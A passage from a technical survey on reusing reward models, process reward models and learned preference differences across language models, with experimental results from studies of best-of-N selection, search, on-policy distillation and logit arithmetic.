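| RLHFlow, DeepSeek version | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Poor, even below majority voting | Poor |
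| Skywork | Qwen2.5-Math | A tuned Llama 2 and Qwen2-Math | Improved with more samples | Improved with the 7B scorer only |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math | Improved with more samples | Improved with more samples |

With the best combination of scorer and method, Llama-3.1-8B solved 80.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 66.4% for majority voting and 49.8% for a single attempt. The gains on AIME 2024 were moderate. Larger samples contained a correct solution much more often, but the scorers often failed to pick it.

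Best-of-N usually beat step-by-step search with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow scorers, while search did better with the other two series of scorers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to answers unlike those the scorers were trained on. A scorer that misjudges a new model's steps does more damage when it makes a selection at every step, because the search can't recover a promising start once it has dropped it. If each of ten selections had a 5% chance of dropping the last good candidate, the search would lose it about 40% of the time.

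The weaker scorers may have been worse at judging mathematics. They did badly with both targets, whereas the Qwen2.5-Math scorers also helped a Llama model. The RLHFlow scorers were trained from the same Llama model that they failed to guide, so sharing a starting model was not enough. Scorers that were better at finding wrong steps in a separate test also tended to give higher accuracy after search. These results fit a difference in quality at least as well as a mismatch with the target. None of the scorers was trained on either target's own solutions, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy is lost by using a scorer with a different model.

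The two RLHFlow scorers give better evidence that the source model has a lasting effect on the scorer. Both started from the same Llama model, but one learned from Mistral's solutions and the other from DeepSeek's. The training solutions averaged 237 tokens for the Mistral version and 333 for the DeepSeek version. In one example, the Mistral version gave high scores to short, wrong answers, while search with the DeepSeek version found the correct answer. Search with the DeepSeek version also consistently produced longer output, with nearly twice as many tokens for the same target model and number of candidates. The scorers seem to have kept a length preference from their source models, even when applied to a target model that neither had learned from.

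The best way to use a scorer also depended on the target's size. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, the smaller ones benefited more from search and the larger ones from best-of-N. Best-of-N worked best for the 72B model at every difficulty level. A team that moves an old process reward model to a much stronger target therefore has reason to start with best-of-N, because it exposes the target to fewer of the scorer's errors and because strong models need less help at each step.

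### Moving a scorer to a stronger mathematics model

Zhang and colleagues trained scorers on solutions and completions by a tuned Mistral-7B, then used them to choose among solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. Accuracy rose with the number of samples, but more slowly than when the same scorers chose among Mistral's solutions.

Their explanation matches the example with models A and B. A scorer trained on a weak model learns to mark down steps that the weak model couldn't finish, even if the stronger model could. But a stronger model also makes fewer errors for a scorer to catch, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. An outcome reward model, which judges only the finished solution, was trained on the same Mistral data. It did worse than the process reward models on the unfamiliar model, where its accuracy fell instead of rising.

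In a second test, the scorers came from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct's completions. The target was OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, which another team had tuned on 14 million problems. On its own, this target model solved 66.2% of MATH500 problems.

| Labels used to train the scorer | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 67.5 | 69.3 | 68.3 |
| Hard | 69.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues' label | 69.1 | 70.5 | 70.4 |

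All three scorers helped a target model that was much better than their source. Increasing the number of samples from 16 to 64 brought no further gain, and accuracy fell with soft and hard labels, which is a sign of overoptimisation. Zhang and colleagues saw the same problem when the DeepSeek-trained scorers judged the source model's own solutions, so the change of model can't be the only cause.

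Hard labels did slightly better than soft ones, as expected if they depend less on the source model. But they also usually did better without a transfer, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less noise in the labels. The scorers may have had another advantage in this test, because they and the target both descend from Llama-3.1-8B.

### Guiding a team of agents from another family

The best evidence that a process reward model can work with a different model family comes from *MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025). They studied teams of agents, which are copies of a language model that play different roles and pass messages to one another. For school mathematics, one agent restates the question, the next plans a solution, a third carries it out and a fourth checks it. After each message, the process reward model scores the conversation so far.

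The training data depend on the agents' ability to finish a conversation correctly. For every problem, the software ran 40 simulated conversations between Qwen2.5-1.5B agents. Each conversation scored +1 if its final answer was right and −1 if it was wrong, and each message's score was the average over the conversations that included it. A 7B scorer then learned, using the Bradley-Terry loss, to predict which of two alternative messages had the higher score.

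Yazdani and colleagues then replaced the agents with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has a different tokenizer, and kept the scorer unchanged. A tree search used the scores to decide which conversations to continue. The baseline search favoured the messages that the agents themselves gave the highest probability. The table shows the gain over this baseline in points, and compares the share of the gain that remained after the change of agents with the share kept by an outcome reward model of the same size.

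| Test | Gain with the Qwen agents | Gain with the Llama agents | Share kept | Share kept by the outcome reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 20.4 | 11.2 | 55% | 54% |
| MATH, competition problems | 9.3 | 8.7 | 94% | 95% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 14.7 | 13.0 | 88% | 88% |
| LogiQA, logical reasoning | 9.0 | 8.7 | 97% | 96% |

The process reward model kept most of its gain on three of the four tests. The outcome reward model, which judges only finished conversations, lost almost the same share of its gain as the process reward model on every test. If most of the loss had come from depending on which model finishes the answer, the process reward model should have lost more. The shares are imprecise, especially for the outcome reward model, whose gains were only 3 to 7 points. Still, this is the most direct comparison available between the two kinds of module,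 and it shows no extra loss from judging unfinished answers.

The scorer's size may help explain this. It was larger than any of the agents and could probably detect many wrong messages by itself, whichever agents completed the task. With the Qwen agents, a 1.5B scorer gained only 7.3 points on GSM8K, compared with 20.4 for the 7B scorer. Many of the choices were also probably between a sound message and a faulty one, and the sound message ranks higher for both sets of agents. The ranking can reverse only when both messages are sound and each set of agents does better with a different one.

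On GSM8K, switching from Qwen to Llama agents while keeping the old scorer lowered accuracy with tree search by 7.6 points, from 82.9% to 75.3%. Without any search, the Llama agents did better, solving 52.6% of the problems compared with 47.2% for the Qwen agents. The loss also depended on the search method. When a simpler beam search used the same scorer, the Llama agents were slightly ahead, at 78.2% to 77.5%.

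Changing the agents' roles reduced accuracy less than changing the model did. Yazdani and colleagues reused the scorer on GSM8K with two other teams of Qwen agents, one that criticised and revised a solution and one that compared two independent solutions. The tree search reached 81.4% and 80.9% with these teams, close to the original team's 82.9%.

### When the policy keeps improving

Training can turn a policy into a different model. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a 3B Llama model to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In each round, the current policy first played 10,000 games. A scorer learned from these games to predict the expected success after each action, which makes it a value function for that policy. Reinforcement learning then trained the policy to choose actions with higher scores.

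Choudhury also used the scorers during play, for best-of-16 sampling at every turn.

| Policy | Scorer learned from | Success alone | Success with the scorer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial policy | 64.9% | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| After round 1 | Initial policy | 73.9% | 84.3% | 10.4 |
| After round 2 | Policy after round 1 | 85.8% | 88.8% | 3.0 |
| After round 3 | Policy after round 2 | 88.1% | 91.0% | 2.9 |

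The first scorer helped the next policy more than three times as much as it helped the policy it had learned from. This may be because picking a good action is only useful if the policy proposes one and can then finish the task, and the improved policy was better at both. So a value function learned from a weaker model can still work well with a stronger one, at least when the difference between them is small.

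The gains in later rounds were smaller, but this doesn't show that scorers stop working as the policy changes, because each later policy used a scorer from the policy immediately before it, so the scorers were equally out of date. There were also fewer failures left to prevent, and Choudhury attributes the small gains to this and to overoptimisation. The test had 134 games, so a gain of 3 points means four more successes. A direct test of whether scorers go out of date would use the first scorer with the policies from rounds 2 and 3.

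The training method assumes that a scorer is reliable only for policies close to the one whose games it was trained on. A KL penalty therefore keeps each new policy close to the previous one, and a new scorer is trained in the next round. Even so, when one run continued past 400 training steps, the policy's success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the scorer's rewards kept rising.

### Giving lower scores when in doubt

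Qiao and colleagues propose BayesianPRM, a method that tries to correct both parts of the error at once. They first checked that the second part exists. They took an ordinary scorer trained on completions by InternVL2.5 models, which read images as well as text, and compared its scores with how often the small InternVL2.5-2B correctly completed the same kinds of unfinished solutions. The scores were too high on average, and more so on an unfamiliar set of problems.

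BayesianPRM replaces the single score with a weighted average of twenty:

1. Twenty small scoring heads share one 8B model. Each head includes a fixed random component, which keeps the heads from all learning the same scores.
2. A further small network learns from held-out solutions which heads tend to be accurate on which texts, and gives those heads more weight.
3. The software then shifts weight towards the heads with the lowest scores.

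If head $m$ gives the score $r_m$ and has weight $w_m$ after the second step, its final weight is

$$w'_m \;\propto\; w_m\, e^{-r_m/\beta}$$

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the sign of the reward reversed. Qiao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. If three equally reliable heads give scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, their final weights are 87%, 12% and 2%, and the combined score falls from 0.60 to 0.51. If all three heads gave 0.6, the combined score would stay at 0.6.

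The size of the correction therefore depends on how much the heads disagree, not on the target model. This is a weakness if the aim is to correct for a change of model. Twenty heads trained on model A's completions could all score the algebraic approach at 0.8, and no reweighting would lower that to B's 0.2. The method works only to the extent that the heads disagree most where the target falls furthest short of the source, which is plausible for unfamiliar problems but not guaranteed.

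In the main test, the scorers chose the best of sixteen answers to questions about images. Neither target had produced the training completions, although InternVL3-8B belongs to the same series as the models that did. The table gives the average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Method | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 51.79 | 49.39 |
| Majority voting | 54.32 | 52.19 |
| Ordinary process reward model | 54.96 | 52.24 |
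| BayesianPRM | 56.50 | 53.05 |

With the Qwen model, the ordinary scorer was no better than majority voting. BayesianPRM beat the ordinary scorer by 0.81 points with Qwen and by 1.54 points with InternVL3-8B. Removing the shift towards low scores lowered InternVL3-8B's results by 0.6 to 1.1 points on each benchmark, so this step provides about half of the gain. The strength of the shift has to be tuned, because too strong a shift makes the scores too low and the best strength differed between benchmarks.

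Another experiment by Qiao and colleagues suggests that the mismatch between models matters little for best-of-N. They relabelled the held-out solutions with completions by InternVL3-8B itself, so that the weighting network learned from the target's own success rates. The mean squared error of the scores fell from 0.173 to 0.123, but accuracy in choosing among sixteen answers rose only from 56.50 to 56.75, less than the typical variation between training runs. The scores became much better estimates of the target's chances of success without much changing which answer won. This would be expected in best-of-N, because the target has already finished every answer. Step-by-step search depends more on those chances, so better estimates could make a larger difference there.

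## Can a learned difference be trained into another model?

A developer who trains the difference between an expert and a reference into the target no longer has to run three models for every token. But training also fixes the strength of the preference in the weights, so to weaken or remove it, the developer has to train again or go back to an earlier copy.

### Scoring the target's own answers

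The method extends on-policy distillation. As in the experiments on mismatched tokenizers, the target writes the answers and a teacher model scores each token. Each token's reward is the teacher's log-probability for that token minus the target's, and each update makes tokens with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

This method trains the target to imitate the teacher, ideally until both give every token the same probability. If the teacher is a small tuned model and the target is a larger, newer one, the target also learns the small model's weaknesses.

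Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, show where the unwanted part comes from. With the expert as teacher, the reward for a token $v$ at the start of training splits into two terms:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{expert}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{target}}(v)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{expert}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{reference}}(v)} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{reference}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{target}}(v)}$$

The first term is the implicit reward, which records what tuning changed. The second is the mismatch between the two models before tuning, and it would be there even if tuning had changed nothing. Relative transfer drops the mismatch and holds the target near its own starting point instead. With $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{target}}$ for a frozen copy of it from before training, the reward becomes

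$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{expert}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{reference}}(v)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\text{target}}(v)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, training aims at exactly the distribution that logit arithmetic computes with three models. The earlier example with three tokens shows how the two kinds of training differ.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
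|---|---|---|---|
| Target before training | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Reward due to tuning | −0.92 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Reward due to mismatch | −0.18 | 1.10 | −0.41 |
| Target after ideal imitation | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Target after ideal relative transfer | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

Tuning did not change the source model's probability for token C, but imitation still lowers the target's from 30% to 20% because the source base model gave C a lower probability than the target did. Relative transfer removes the influence of this difference between the base models. Imitation is not always worse, though, because the difference can also reflect useful knowledge if the expert is the better model overall.

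Relative transfer keeps one weakness of logit arithmetic. Feng and colleagues credit each token only with its own log-ratio, not with the rewards of later tokens, so the target model doesn't learn to choose an opening based on how well it can finish the response.

### Does subtracting the reference help?

Three methods from July 2026 use this signal. Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Delta Distillation*, take the expert from a larger model in the target's family. Feng and colleagues take it from a smaller model improved by reinforcement learning, and Fu and colleagues from a smaller or older one. The table compares mathematics scores for relative transfer and for imitation of the same expert. Qwen3's thinking mode makes the model reason at length before it answers.

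| Study | Expert and reference | Target | Before | After imitation | After relative transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heo and colleagues | Qwen3-30B, tuned and base | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 46.9 | 65.9 | 71.6 |
| Heo and colleagues | Qwen3-30B, tuned and base | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 73.7 | 72.2 | 75.9 |
| Feng and colleagues | JustRL-1.5B and R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | about 50 | 63.1 |
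| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, after and before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 17.3 | 28.3 | 36.6 |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, after and before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 17.3 | 43.6 | 47.5 |
| Fu and colleagues | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 17.3 | 44.1 | 52.5 |

Relative transfer did better than imitation in every row, even where the expert was much larger than the target. Heo and colleagues illustrate one reason with a deliberately wrong solution to a Python question, in which the plus sign joins 2 and 3 into 23. Imitation rewarded some of the wrong words because the target gave them an even lower probability than the teacher did. Relative transfer penalised them because the tuned teacher gave them a lower probability than its base did. Results were weaker on Gemma 4, Google's open model. Relative transfer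 raised its mathematics average from 60.6 to 67.8 but lowered its programming average from 55.2 to 49.5, and imitation lowered programming to 36.9.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, transfer improved a target that was already much stronger than the expert. It raised Qwen3-4B from 72.5 to 77.6 on AIME 2024, where the expert scored 51.3. The training used only the first 2,000 tokens of each answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, extending this to 6,000 tokens lowered its average score over two years of AIME from 48.8 to 45.6. A plausible reason is that the small models' log-ratio becomes unreliable late in a long solution that neither of them would have written.

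Fu and colleagues also tested whether a small model's learned difference resembles the one that direct training produces in a larger model. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning and compared its before-and-after log-ratio with the signals from Qwen3-1.7B, token by token, on 2,048 answers. The median correlation was 0.64 for the small model's difference and 0.47 for the imitation reward. Much of what reinforcement learning changes in mathematics therefore seems common to both model sizes.

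The time this saves depends on the source model. Feng and colleagues needed about 160 hours for 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on a 1.5B model and 320 hours on a 7B model. Fu and colleagues found that a step on the 4B model was only 6% faster than on the 8B model, and the 4B model needed 1,200 steps before its difference matched 400 steps of direct training on the 8B model. For a single target, transfer therefore takes 485 hours, compared with 165 for direct training. Each additional transfer adds only 25 hours, so transfer is projected to be faster overall from the fourth target on, assuming the difference works on all four.

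### Which differences carry an improvement?

Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Proxy OPD*, tested when such a transfer succeeds. They kept Qwen3-8B as the target, fixed $\lambda$ at 1 and varied the expert and the reference. The scores are averages over eight mathematics competitions, with 16 attempts at each problem. Qwen3-8B started at 18.4.

| What separates expert and reference | Expert | Reference | Expert's score | Expert's lead | Target's gain |
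|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B-RL | Qwen3-1.7B | 25.2 | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B-RL | Qwen3-4B | 44.7 | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Reinforcement learning and size | Qwen3-4B-RL | Qwen3-1.7B | 44.7 | 35.8 | 25.9 |
| Several kinds of tuning | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9 | 42.1 | 32.2 |
| Training on correct solutions | Qwen3-4B-SFT | Qwen3-4B | 36.0 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
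| Training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | R1-Distill-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 24.6 |
| Size | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | 17.8 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| Size | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-1.7B | 19.5 | 10.6 | 3.1 |
| Size | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 19.5 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Size | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 18.4 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Generation | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 18.4 | 16.6 | 8.2 |

Every difference that came from task training helped, and the target gained 60% to 100% of the expert's lead. It didn't matter much whether the expert had learned from rewards or from worked solutions. When the differences came from model size, the target gained only 30% to 38% of the lead in the two cases where the lead was sizeable.

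The size of the lead may explain part of this contrast. Task training also produced much larger leads, and the lead and the gain correlated at 0.96 across the experiments. In one of the two size differences with almost no lead, Qwen3-8B was both the expert and the target, so training could only exaggerate what the target already did.

The last row compares two model generations of about the same size, although Wu and colleagues count it among the size differences. Only Qwen3-8B had been through its developer's assistant tuning, and Qwen2.5-7B had not, so the difference probably includes some task training. The pair's lead and gain are both close to those of Qwen3-1.7B-RL, the task-trained pair with the smallest lead. Differences in size therefore seem to transfer less well than differences from tuning, but the evidence comes from two pairs.

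Some of these gains matter little to a team that already has the expert. Transfer from Qwen3-4B-RL brought Qwen3-8B to 45.3, only 0.6 points above the 4B expert, but transfer from the two experts descended from Qwen2.5 brought their target 7 to 9 points above the experts.

### Choosing the reference

The reference can be a model other than the one the expert started from. Wu and colleagues kept Qwen3-4B-RL as the expert and Qwen3-8B as the target, and tried five references.

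| Reference | Target's gain |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B after 100 steps of the same reinforcement learning | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, the target's own starting point | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, the expert's own starting point | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.1 |

If the reference is the target's own starting point and $\lambda$ is 1, the starting point cancels out of the reward, leaving ordinary imitation. Imitation reached 23.9 points here, so subtracting the expert's base instead added only 2.9. The advantage was larger with weaker experts. For example, it was 8.3 points when Fu and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B.

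Wu and colleagues describe the reference as a filter that removes what it has in common with the expert. This fits the poor result with the partly trained checkpoint, which already contained most of the improvement. It fits less well with another of their experiments, which used the step-1,200 checkpoint as the expert and the step-500 model as the reference. The expert's lead was again only about 5 points, but the target gained 25.0. Perhaps the later steps kept pushing the same tokens in the same direction after the scores had nearly stopped rising. If so, an expert's lead in accuracy is a poor guide to how much a target can gain from training on the difference.

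*Waypoint-OPD* (2026) uses a checkpoint from the middle of training to judge which parts of the difference are reliable. It compares how the first and second halves of reinforcement learning changed each token's probability, and suppresses the difference where one half raised the probability and the other lowered it. It had the highest average score of the distillation methods compared in all six combinations of domain and target model.

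### The same difference in other targets

A difference that worked well for one target model could fail completely for another. Wu and colleagues applied the differences from four expert-reference pairs to six targets. The table lists each target's starting score, followed by its gain.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
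| *Starting score* | *8.9* | *17.8* | *18.4* | *1.8* | *6.9* | *0.8* |
| Qwen3-1.7B-RL and Qwen3-1.7B | +16.1 | +13.6 | +9.8 | −1.6 | −1.7 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-RL and Qwen3-4B | +17.6 | +26.9 | +26.8 | −1.7 | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-RL and Qwen3-1.7B | +18.7 | +27.9 | +25.9 | −1.8 | −2.5 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-RL and Qwen2.5-3B | +17.5 | +28.1 | +29.1 | +6.7 | +2.3 | +5.8 |

With a Qwen3 reference, the Qwen2.5 targets gained almost nothing, and Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly all of its already low performance. With Qwen2.5-3B as the reference instead, all three targets improved, but only modestly. Qwen2.5-7B reached 8.5, less than a fifth of the expert's 44.7.

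The rescue may also have little to do with transferring a difference. Qwen2.5-3B behaves much like Qwen2.5-7B, with a KL divergence of only 0.10 between them, so subtracting it is close to subtracting the target's own starting point, which gives ordinary imitation. A run with Qwen2.5-7B as its own reference would show how much of the 6.7 points imitation alone can produce.

KL divergence between the target and the reference didn't predict which transfers worked. Wu and colleagues measured it on answers each target generated after its training, so a developer couldn't measure exactly the same thing beforehand.

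Two other measurements tracked success more closely. In successful runs, the target's most likely tokens came to overlap more with the expert's, while in failed runs the overlap stayed flat. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on its training problems but stayed near zero on the test problems. Developers can use these signs to detect a failing transfer early, but the signs are less useful for explaining why it fails.

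### Is the model family the obstacle?

Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to incompatibility between model generations. If so, the incompatibility applies in only one direction. The largest gain for Qwen3-8B came from a difference between two Qwen2.5 models, and Feng and colleagues' pair, which also descends from Qwen2.5, improved both Qwen3 models they tried. The generation of the reference also hardly mattered for Qwen3 targets.

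The failing targets also all started out solving hardly any of the problems. On-policy training rewards only tokens that the target proposes, so if the target never begins a workable solution, the expert's difference has no good steps to reinforce. But the starting score alone can't explain the failures, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 6.9, not far below Qwen3-1.7B's 8.9, and only Qwen3-1.7B improved with Qwen3 references.

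Starting scores may understate what the Qwen3 models can do. Fu and colleagues switched thinking off, and Wu and colleagues report nearly the same starting scores. In Heo and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B scored 28.3 on AIME 2024 with thinking off and 76.0 with it on. The best transfer by Wu and colleagues reached 70.0 there. Much of the gain could therefore come from long reasoning that the model had already learned but wasn't using. The Qwen2.5 targets had no thinking mode. Targets that already reasoned at length gained less, with increases of 5 to 10 points on AIME 2024 for Feng and colleagues and 1.5 to 3.5 points across seven mathematics tests for Heo and colleagues.

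The programming results are a weak counterexample. Qwen2.5-7B started at a reasonable 29.2 on code and still fell by 6.4 points when trained with a Qwen3-4B difference. However, reinforcement learning had improved the Qwen3-4B expert by only 0.8 points, so there was little to transfer. A pair descended from Qwen2.5 again improved Qwen3-8B, by 9.1 points.

The best evidence from models by different developers is encouraging. In *CompassOPD*, Gu, Si and colleagues (2026) noticed that a target model barely benefits from imitating a stronger teacher in another family. Qwen3.5-35B scored 16.7 points higher than Qwen3.5-4B, but the Qwen3-4B models trained to imitate them differed by only 0.1 points. Even Qwen3.5-0.8B would have pushed the target in the same direction as the 35B model on 70% of the aligned pieces of text. Most of the signal thus reflected the family's habits, so they subtracted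 the 0.8B model as the reference. All targets first trained on answers written by the 35B model.

| Target | Before | After training on the teacher's answers | Then imitation | Then relative transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-3B (IBM) | 12.7 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | 26.2 | 28.8 | 34.9 | 37.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 12.8 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.7 |

A difference learned in one model family can evidently improve a model from another when tokens are aligned across their vocabularies. The result also qualifies the finding about size, since the expert and the reference here are a large and a small model of the same series. The preparatory training may have been essential, because it gave the weaker targets some ability and the teacher's way of writing. Gu and colleagues used the same preparation for both methods, so their comparison doesn't show what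 would happen without it.

It is still hard to tell whether transfer fails because the receiving model is too weak or because the models are incompatible. A good test would be to apply a Qwen3 difference to R1-Distill-7B, which descends from Qwen2.5 but already solves 34% of the problems. If that transfer also failed, the case that the two generations are incompatible would be much stronger.

### From checkable answers to preferences

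Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. They show that a learned difference can improve a model's reasoning, but the target model may already partly have this ability. A preference for a certain tone, or for declining certain requests, may be new to the target model.

Fu and colleagues came closest to testing preferences when they tested instruction following. Relative transfer from Qwen3-1.7B raised Qwen3-8B's score from 30.6 to 45.1, but imitation raised it to 47.7. With the 4B expert, relative transfer scored 56.3 and imitation 54.3. They tuned the penalty strength only on mathematics, which may have put instruction following at a disadvantage. When they trained on mathematics, code and instruction following together, mathematics and code improved slightly, but instruction following dropped from 45.1 to 38.8. A developer who adds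 a preference to other training should therefore test the preference separately.

An older method used real preference data. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, train on a fixed set of answers $y$ instead of the target's own. They minimise

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{target}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{expert}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{reference}}(y)}\right)^2$$

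where $|y|$ is the answer's length. The loss makes the target's log-ratio match the small pair's, multiplied by $1/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, they transferred the effect of preference tuning from Qwen2-1.5B to Qwen2-7B, using a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. According to GPT-4o-mini, the result was better than tuning the 7B model directly, though they found the direct method hard to adjust. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the same method raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%. So preferences can transfer in this way between sizes of one family, but these experiments don't test a change of family.

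Training on the target's own answers could make preferences harder to transfer. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes a teacher instructed to write only in Spanish. A student trained on the teacher's answers learned to write in Spanish, but one trained to imitate the teacher on the student's own answers did not, because it hardly ever produced a Spanish word that training could reward. Logit arithmetic avoids this limitation because it can immediately make a very unlikely token the most likely one. For a behaviour that the target almost never shows, a developer would probably need to do some training on the expert's answers first.

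Without answer keys, it is also harder to notice when training has gone too far. Feng and colleagues found that a higher average log-ratio could go with worse accuracy, and that the best penalty differed between pairs of models. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) reports a collapse when a version of the method was used to train agents, which take many actions in a row. After 20 updates, success on two benchmarks was 0%, and on one of them all 800 attempts ran to the length limit without completing a tool call. A collapse this severe is obvious, but a developer would need fresh human judgements to notice that a model had become slightly too flattering or too cautious.

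## What goes wrong when a module meets an unfamiliar model, and what helps?

A preference module can fail on a new model because the guided text becomes unlike the module's training data, or because the module's scores are meaningless for very unlikely tokens. A weak module may also override the target model's better choices. Heavy optimisation can exploit errors in the scores, and the module can carry over biases from its own base model. Some fixes only limit how often or how strongly the module acts, while others require new, labelled answers from the target model.

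### Errors build up as the text grows

Each token a guided model writes is added to the text that the target and the module read next. Neither the target nor the source models would have written this text alone, so the module's scores may be less reliable on it. A bad score leads to a bad token, which makes the text even less familiar. If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, 39% of 500-token answers and 86% of 2,000-token answers would go wrong.

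*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal account of how drift builds up in a single model. Drift is the distance between the text so far and a correct text, and the model's error on the next token adds to it. If the distance measures meaning, a paraphrase counts as no drift. That measure is too loose for a preference module, which can misjudge a correct sentence whose wording is unfamiliar.

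Experiments with guided models are consistent with this account but don't rule out other explanations. Feng and colleagues got worse results when they trained on the first 6,000 tokens of each answer instead of the first 2,000. Zhang and colleagues describe guided solutions with invented contradictions or wrong assumptions that are never corrected, but unguided models make such mistakes too.

One simple remedy is to sample tokens instead of always taking the most likely one. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that sampling made text from ordinary language models more coherent and less repetitive, possibly because some randomness keeps the text closer to the model's training data. Nobody has shown that sampling also helps a guided pair.

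Retraining the module on text from the target model is a more direct fix. Zhang and colleagues compared seven ways of retraining the 1.5B expert that guided their 32B target. They tested each on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which the target alone scored 57.2.

| Retraining of the expert | Guided target's score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2 |
| Preference pairs in which either the target or the expert was right | 63.7 |
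| Only the pairs in which the expert was right | 57.2 |
| Only the pairs in which the target was right | 51.9 |
| Preference pairs from the expert's answers alone | 58.8 |
| Imitation of the target's correct solutions | 44.7 |
| Imitation of the expert's own correct solutions | 55.6 |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 60.9 |

Only one method did better than leaving the expert unchanged, and its 1.5-point advantage amounts to less than one problem. The table is stronger evidence of what to avoid than of what helps. Training the expert to imitate the target's correct solutions, an obvious way to familiarize it with the target's writing, left the guided model 12.5 points below the unguided one. The target's solutions are short, and learning to copy them probably erased the long reasoning that made the expert useful.

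These pairs also came from the target and the expert writing separately, whereas the module has to read text they produce together. Zhang and colleagues note that a fixed set of pairs can't adapt to new kinds of error. Kim and colleagues avoided both problems by training the module while it guided its base model, but this fitted the module closely to that model.

### Large ratios from tiny probabilities

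Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of one in a million and the expert gives it one in 100,000. The ratio is 10, the same as if tuning had raised the token from 5% to 50%. The rise to 50% is a clear change in behaviour, but the gap between the two tiny probabilities may be noise, because neither model's training data contained enough such cases to estimate them well.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Contrastive Decoding*, where they ranked tokens by the log-ratio of a large model's probability to a small model's. In one biographical text, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion. That was still about 40,000 times the small model's probability, so "NetMessage" outranked the correct continuation, "1961".

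Logit arithmetic is less vulnerable to this problem because it multiplies the ratio by the target's own probability. If the target also gave "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, a boost of 40,000 would raise it to only about 0.01%. But a target from another family may give a token a substantial probability where both source models give it almost none, and then a meaningless boost can change which token is chosen. Small boosts can also add up across a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. If all the unsuitable tokens together had a probability of 0.1% and the module raised them tenfold, the model would produce one about once every 100 tokens.

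Li and colleagues' remedy is a plausibility cut-off. The software considers a token $v$ only if the large model, which corresponds to the target here, gives it at least a tenth of the probability of its favourite:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(v \mid s) \;\ge\; 0.1 \,\max_u\, \pi_{\text{target}}(u \mid s)$$

If the favourite has a probability of 60%, the cut-off for other tokens is 6%. If it has 95%, no other token can qualify, so the module has no influence at that position. When Li and colleagues removed the cut-off, the text's similarity to human writing fell from 0.92 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. *LoopCD* (2026), which contrasts later and earlier passes through the same model, uses the cut-off for the same reason.

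The cut-off also blocks some changes that a developer wants. A strict cut-off would have ruled out the four hash signs that Liu and colleagues' guided models learned to put before a final answer. A developer who wants the module to introduce a new format or kind of refusal therefore needs a lower cut-off.

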